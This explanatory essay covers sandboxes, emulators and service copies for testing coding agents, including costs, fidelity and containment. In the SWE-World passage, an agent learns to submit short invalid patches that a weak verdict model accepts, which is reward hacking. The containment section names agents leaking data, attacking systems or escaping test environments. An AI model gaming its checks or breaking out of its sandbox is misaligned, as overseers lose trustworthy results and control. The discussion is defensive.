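*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 334 issues from 40 projects in nine languages. An agent has to produce a working container and a test that fails before the known fix and passes after it. The best of ten models succeeded on 37.7% of the issues, and the most common reason for failure was that the container didn't build. *DOCKSMITH* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specially for this job, which reached 39.7%. It submitted an answer for 58.3% of the issues, so nearly a third of the environments it submitted didn't work. It succeeded on 63% of the issues in Go and 51% in Python, but only 19% in Java and 16% in C++, where setup often depends on particular compilers and system libraries.

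Building a sandbox from a project's own Dockerfile often fails. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), builds succeeded for only 9% of randomly chosen projects that had one.

Two other systems have much higher reported success rates, partly because their tests were easier. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the job among agents that scan the project, plan the setup, write the recipe and diagnose failures. With four older models, the system produced a working container for an average of 43.5 of 54 projects, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code using the same models. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes Graph2Env, which records everything a project needs and whether the environment already has it. Graph2Env repeats the whole setup from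 a clean start before it accepts an environment.

| System | What counted as success | Success rate | Average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DockSmith | A test fails before the fix and passes after it | 39.7% of 334 issues | 1.13 GB |
| EnvAgent | The container builds and runs | 81% of 54 projects | |
| Claude Code | The project's tests load | 71.5% of 200 projects | 0.98 GB |
| Graph2Env | The project's tests load | 81.0% of 200 projects | 3.31 GB |

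Getting a test to load is much easier than getting it to pass. When Pan and colleagues ran the tests in Graph2Env's environments, an average of 59.3% of each project's tests passed, counting projects with no working environment as failures. In the environments that loaded, about 56% of the failing tests gave an error that usually meant a required service, such as a database, wasn't running. Another 22% had errors that typically came from missing settings. Agents have become fairly good at installing packages, but services and settings are harder, and they account for many of the differences between sandbox and production.

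The last few environments can cost far more than the first. EnvAgent built 41 working containers for about $15 in total with Claude Haiku 3.5 and 49 for about $567 with Claude Opus 4, so the extra eight cost about $69 each. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap model and using an expensive one only where the cheap one fails. If Opus 4 had attempted only the 13 projects that Haiku failed on, the total would have been about $150.

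Newer models have changed these prices. Claude Opus 5 took a median of seven minutes and $1.05 per project to get the tests to load in the 200 projects that Pan and colleagues used. They kept only projects where this had worked, so these medians exclude the time and money spent on failures.

### Storing, running and updating

Storage is cheap by comparison. According to Mazhar and colleagues, storing 100 terabytes on Azure costs between $91 and $1,545 a month, depending on how quickly the data has to be available. If all of OpenSWE's images were as large as DockSmith's, they would take up about 51 terabytes and cost at most $800 a month. If they were as large as Graph2Env's, they would cost at most about $2,300 a month. Graph2Env's images are large mainly because it installs compilers for most projects and rarely deletes downloaded files. A clean-up step could remove much of this extra data.

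Large images also take time to copy and start, which matters more when thousands of sandboxes run at once. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) avoids using a full image for each task and reduces storage to about 5% of the usual amount. It also starts faster because it skips much of the work of setting up a separate container.

Running an agent in an environment can soon cost more than building the environment did. OpenSWE's $576,000 paid for at least 181,000 attempts, or up to about $3 each, so seven attempts could cost as much as building the environment. A team that runs its tests in the sandbox without an agent would pay much less.

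Environments also stop working. When Fu and colleagues tried 21,300 environments from SWE-rebench, an earlier collection, about 12% rejected the known fix on the new machines, and the team dropped them. At $20 each, replacing those 2,500 would cost $50,000. An imitation of a live service needs even closer attention, because the owner can change the service at any time. LocalStack's developers check every week whether Amazon has changed its specifications, but that check misses changes in behaviour that the specifications don't cover.

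### Sending only the risky tests to the real service

One way to save money is to use an emulator wherever it behaves like the real cloud, but it is hard to know where that is. Mazhar and colleagues found that 37% of the cloud operations they tested behaved differently on an emulator. Their tool, ET, runs every test on the emulator first, records the calls the test makes, and uses one of three policies to decide whether to repeat it on the real cloud.

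Under the first policy, ET uses a list of operations known to differ and repeats any test that used one of them in the cloud. The second policy doesn't need this list. ET repeats a test in the cloud unless its sequence of calls, including the data sent and received, has already given the same result there and on the emulator. If the results match, ET saves the sequence so that it can skip later tests that produce it. The third policy combines the two, so ET repeats a test in the cloud only if the test used a differing operation and its sequence is new.

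Mazhar and colleagues tried ET on five successive versions of each of five projects:

| Project | Cloud calls without ET | Saved by first policy | Saved by second | Saved by both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans | 117,905 | 29.4% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| DurableTask | 79,654 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IdentityAzureTable | 9,860 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Insights | 5,249 | 4.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Streamstone | 590 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

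The combined policy saved between 0% and 100% of calls, depending on the project. Over all five projects it saved only about 22%, because it saved relatively little on the two that made the most calls. It saved nothing on DurableTask because every test used an operation that behaves differently on the emulator and in the cloud, and the order of the calls kept changing. DurableTask was also the project where most tests had wrongly passed on the emulator, so sending all its tests to the cloud was the right decision. The second policy would probably save more if it had more than five versions to learn from.

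Both policies can go wrong. The list of differing operations may be incomplete, and a sequence that matched last month may no longer match after the service changes. An occasional full run on the real cloud would reveal either problem.

The savings also matter less than the percentages suggest. Running Orleans' 189 cloud tests 500 times on Azure cost $74.50, or about 15 cents per run. If cost is proportional to the number of calls, ET would save about $22 over those 500 runs, which is less than most companies pay an engineer for an hour. A project like Orleans might as well run everything on Azure. Other projects use much more expensive services, and for some the main obstacle is slow replies or having to give the sandbox a login.

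### Copies of services built by agents

Some services are hard to test against however much a team spends, because they limit how often a program can call them or block accounts that behave unusually. StrongDM, which makes software that manages access to company systems, had coding agents build working copies of six such services: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's technology chief, argues in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that such copies were always possible but too expensive to be worth building until agents could write them.

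StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says that the company's copies of real services can run thousands of test scenarios an hour without usage fees, and let developers try failures that would be dangerous on a live service. It also says that the team compares each copy with the real service until it stops finding differences. StrongDM gives no error rate for the copies and no figure for what they cost to build.

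An outside account, *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), confirms that the copies exist, but not that they are accurate. It describes a visit in October 2025, when the three-person team was three months old and already had copies of about half a dozen services. The agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. One of the developers later said that the team also required each copy to work with the most popular public client libraries, which other programs use to call the service.

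That requirement is useful, but it only shows that a copy can answer normal requests. A copy that also accepted requests the real service rejects could still meet it, and faulty code would then pass, as it did when Azurite accepted a malformed address.

The price of the copies is unclear too. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, but that covers all of the agents' work. Willison puts this spending at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

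Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks who is responsible when agents write the software, the tests and the copies of services it runs against. The agents that build a copy and those that test it may miss the same mistakes, as with mocks that agents write for their own code. Comparing the copy with the live service reduces this risk, but someone still has to choose which calls to compare. If an agent doesn't know that Okta treats a certain request specially, it may leave that behaviour out of both the copy and the tests. Before relying on such a copy, a customer should ask how many operations the comparison covered, who chose the calls, and when it last ran.

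A model that writes a cloud emulator directly from the documentation may leave out data and checks, as Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues found in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*. Their system, CloudEmu, first has the model turn the documentation into a formal list of each resource's states and permitted changes. For instance, the documented limit on the size of a subnet (a block of network addresses) becomes a check in the code. In a preliminary test, CloudEmu covered all the operations of Amazon's Network Firewall service, while LocalStack covered 11%. Coverage means that an operation exists in the emulator, but it may still behave incorrectly. The test also left out the stage of CloudEmu's design that compares the emulator with the real cloud and repairs differences.

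### Predicting the result of a run

An environment that never runs the project may take the least work to maintain. In *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads and edits real files in a simple sandbox that lacks the project's dependencies. When the agent tries to run code, a language model predicts the output, error messages and exit code. When it submits its patch, a second model predicts the test report and whether the patch passes. The researchers trained both models on records of real runs in containers.

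An agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with feedback from real runs, but 60.2% with feedback from the best predictor. The model that predicts the final verdict was right 77% of the time, and 78% of the patches it predicted would pass did pass. Its published scores imply that about 55% of all the patches were correct and that it predicted a pass for about 27% of the incorrect ones. A predicted pass is therefore some evidence that a patch is correct, but much weaker evidence than a real run of the same tests.

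Even these results depend on both models seeing the reference patch, which doesn't exist when a user asks for new code, such as an invoice function. The models also predict the code's behavior without running it, a weakness that SolidCoder addressed by replacing imagined runs with real ones.

SWE-World looks more useful for training. Sun and colleagues trained one model on 5,700 records of work with predicted feedback and another on the same number with real feedback. The model trained on predicted feedback solved 52.2% of the benchmark and the other solved 51.4%, a difference of about four tasks. Training can apparently tolerate some wrong feedback, but not when the errors are easy to exploit. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent based on verdicts from a less accurate model that didn't reason before answering. After about 20 training steps, the agent began to submit short, invalid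 patches that the verdict model wrongly accepted.

### Fidelity against containment

Real credentials, data and network access make a sandbox more faithful, but each also gives the code a way to do harm outside it.

| Addition to the sandbox | Faults it can reveal | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| A login for the billing service | Rejected requests, slow replies, missing permissions | The code changes real invoices or leaks the login |
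| Recent customer data | Refunds, missing currencies, other odd records | Personal data ends up in logs or leaves the sandbox |
| Open internet access | Failed downloads, changes to outside services | The agent sends data out, attacks other systems or looks up the answer |

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed incidents in which their own test environments had reached outside systems. An environment labeled "sandbox" or "test" may not be isolated, so before an agent starts, separate software should try to reach a forbidden address and read a forbidden file from inside it, and stop the run if either attempt succeeds.

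Developers can get some of the fidelity with less danger. A billing service may offer test accounts that use the real software with made-up invoices. If the code needs a live account, developers can make the login read-only and set it to expire after an hour. A network filter can allow connections to the billing service and block all others.

Another precaution is to separate writing the code from checking it. The agent works in a closed sandbox, and other software then runs the code in a more faithful one, so the agent never handles the login. The agent's code still runs with that login and could still do harm, so the login still needs narrow permissions. The software should also remove customer data from error messages before the agent reads them.

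Copies of services largely avoid this conflict. An agent can delete every user in an imitation of Okta without locking anyone out, and the sandbox can stay offline. These benefits may be a better reason to build a copy than saving on usage fees, especially for testing destructive operations. Someone still needs occasional, carefully limited access to the real service to check that the copy matches it on the operations that matter.

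### When more fidelity pays

A more faithful sandbox is worth buying if the losses it prevents are likely to exceed its cost. For a team that releases *n* changes a year, the condition is:

*n* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the share of changes that contain a fault the better sandbox would catch and the existing checks would miss, and *L* is the average loss from such a fault. *C* is the full yearly cost, including upkeep and the expected damage from any weaker containment. If the better sandbox also produces fewer false alarms, the team can subtract the value of the time saved from *C*.

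Suppose the invoice team releases 1,000 changes a year, and an emulator of the billing service would cost $20,000 a year. If 0.5% of the changes have a fault that only the emulator would catch, it would keep five faults a year out of production. At an average loss of $6,000 per fault, that would save $30,000, which is more than the emulator costs. Now suppose the team adopts canary releases, which are a cheaper way to check changes and limit the average loss to $600 per fault. The emulator would then save only $3,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

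The emulator may be worth its cost if the faults send money to the wrong accounts, because a canary release can't undo the payments and the average loss may stay high. By contrast, a run of Orleans' tests on Azure costs only 15 cents, so the tests would pay for themselves if one run in 10,000 prevented a loss of more than about $1,500.

*q* is the hardest number to know. A team can estimate it by running a few months of past changes through both the old checks and a trial version of the new ones, then counting the real faults that only the new ones catch. If the trial shows that the tests are the weak point, for instance because none of them includes a refund, the team should spend its money on better tests first.
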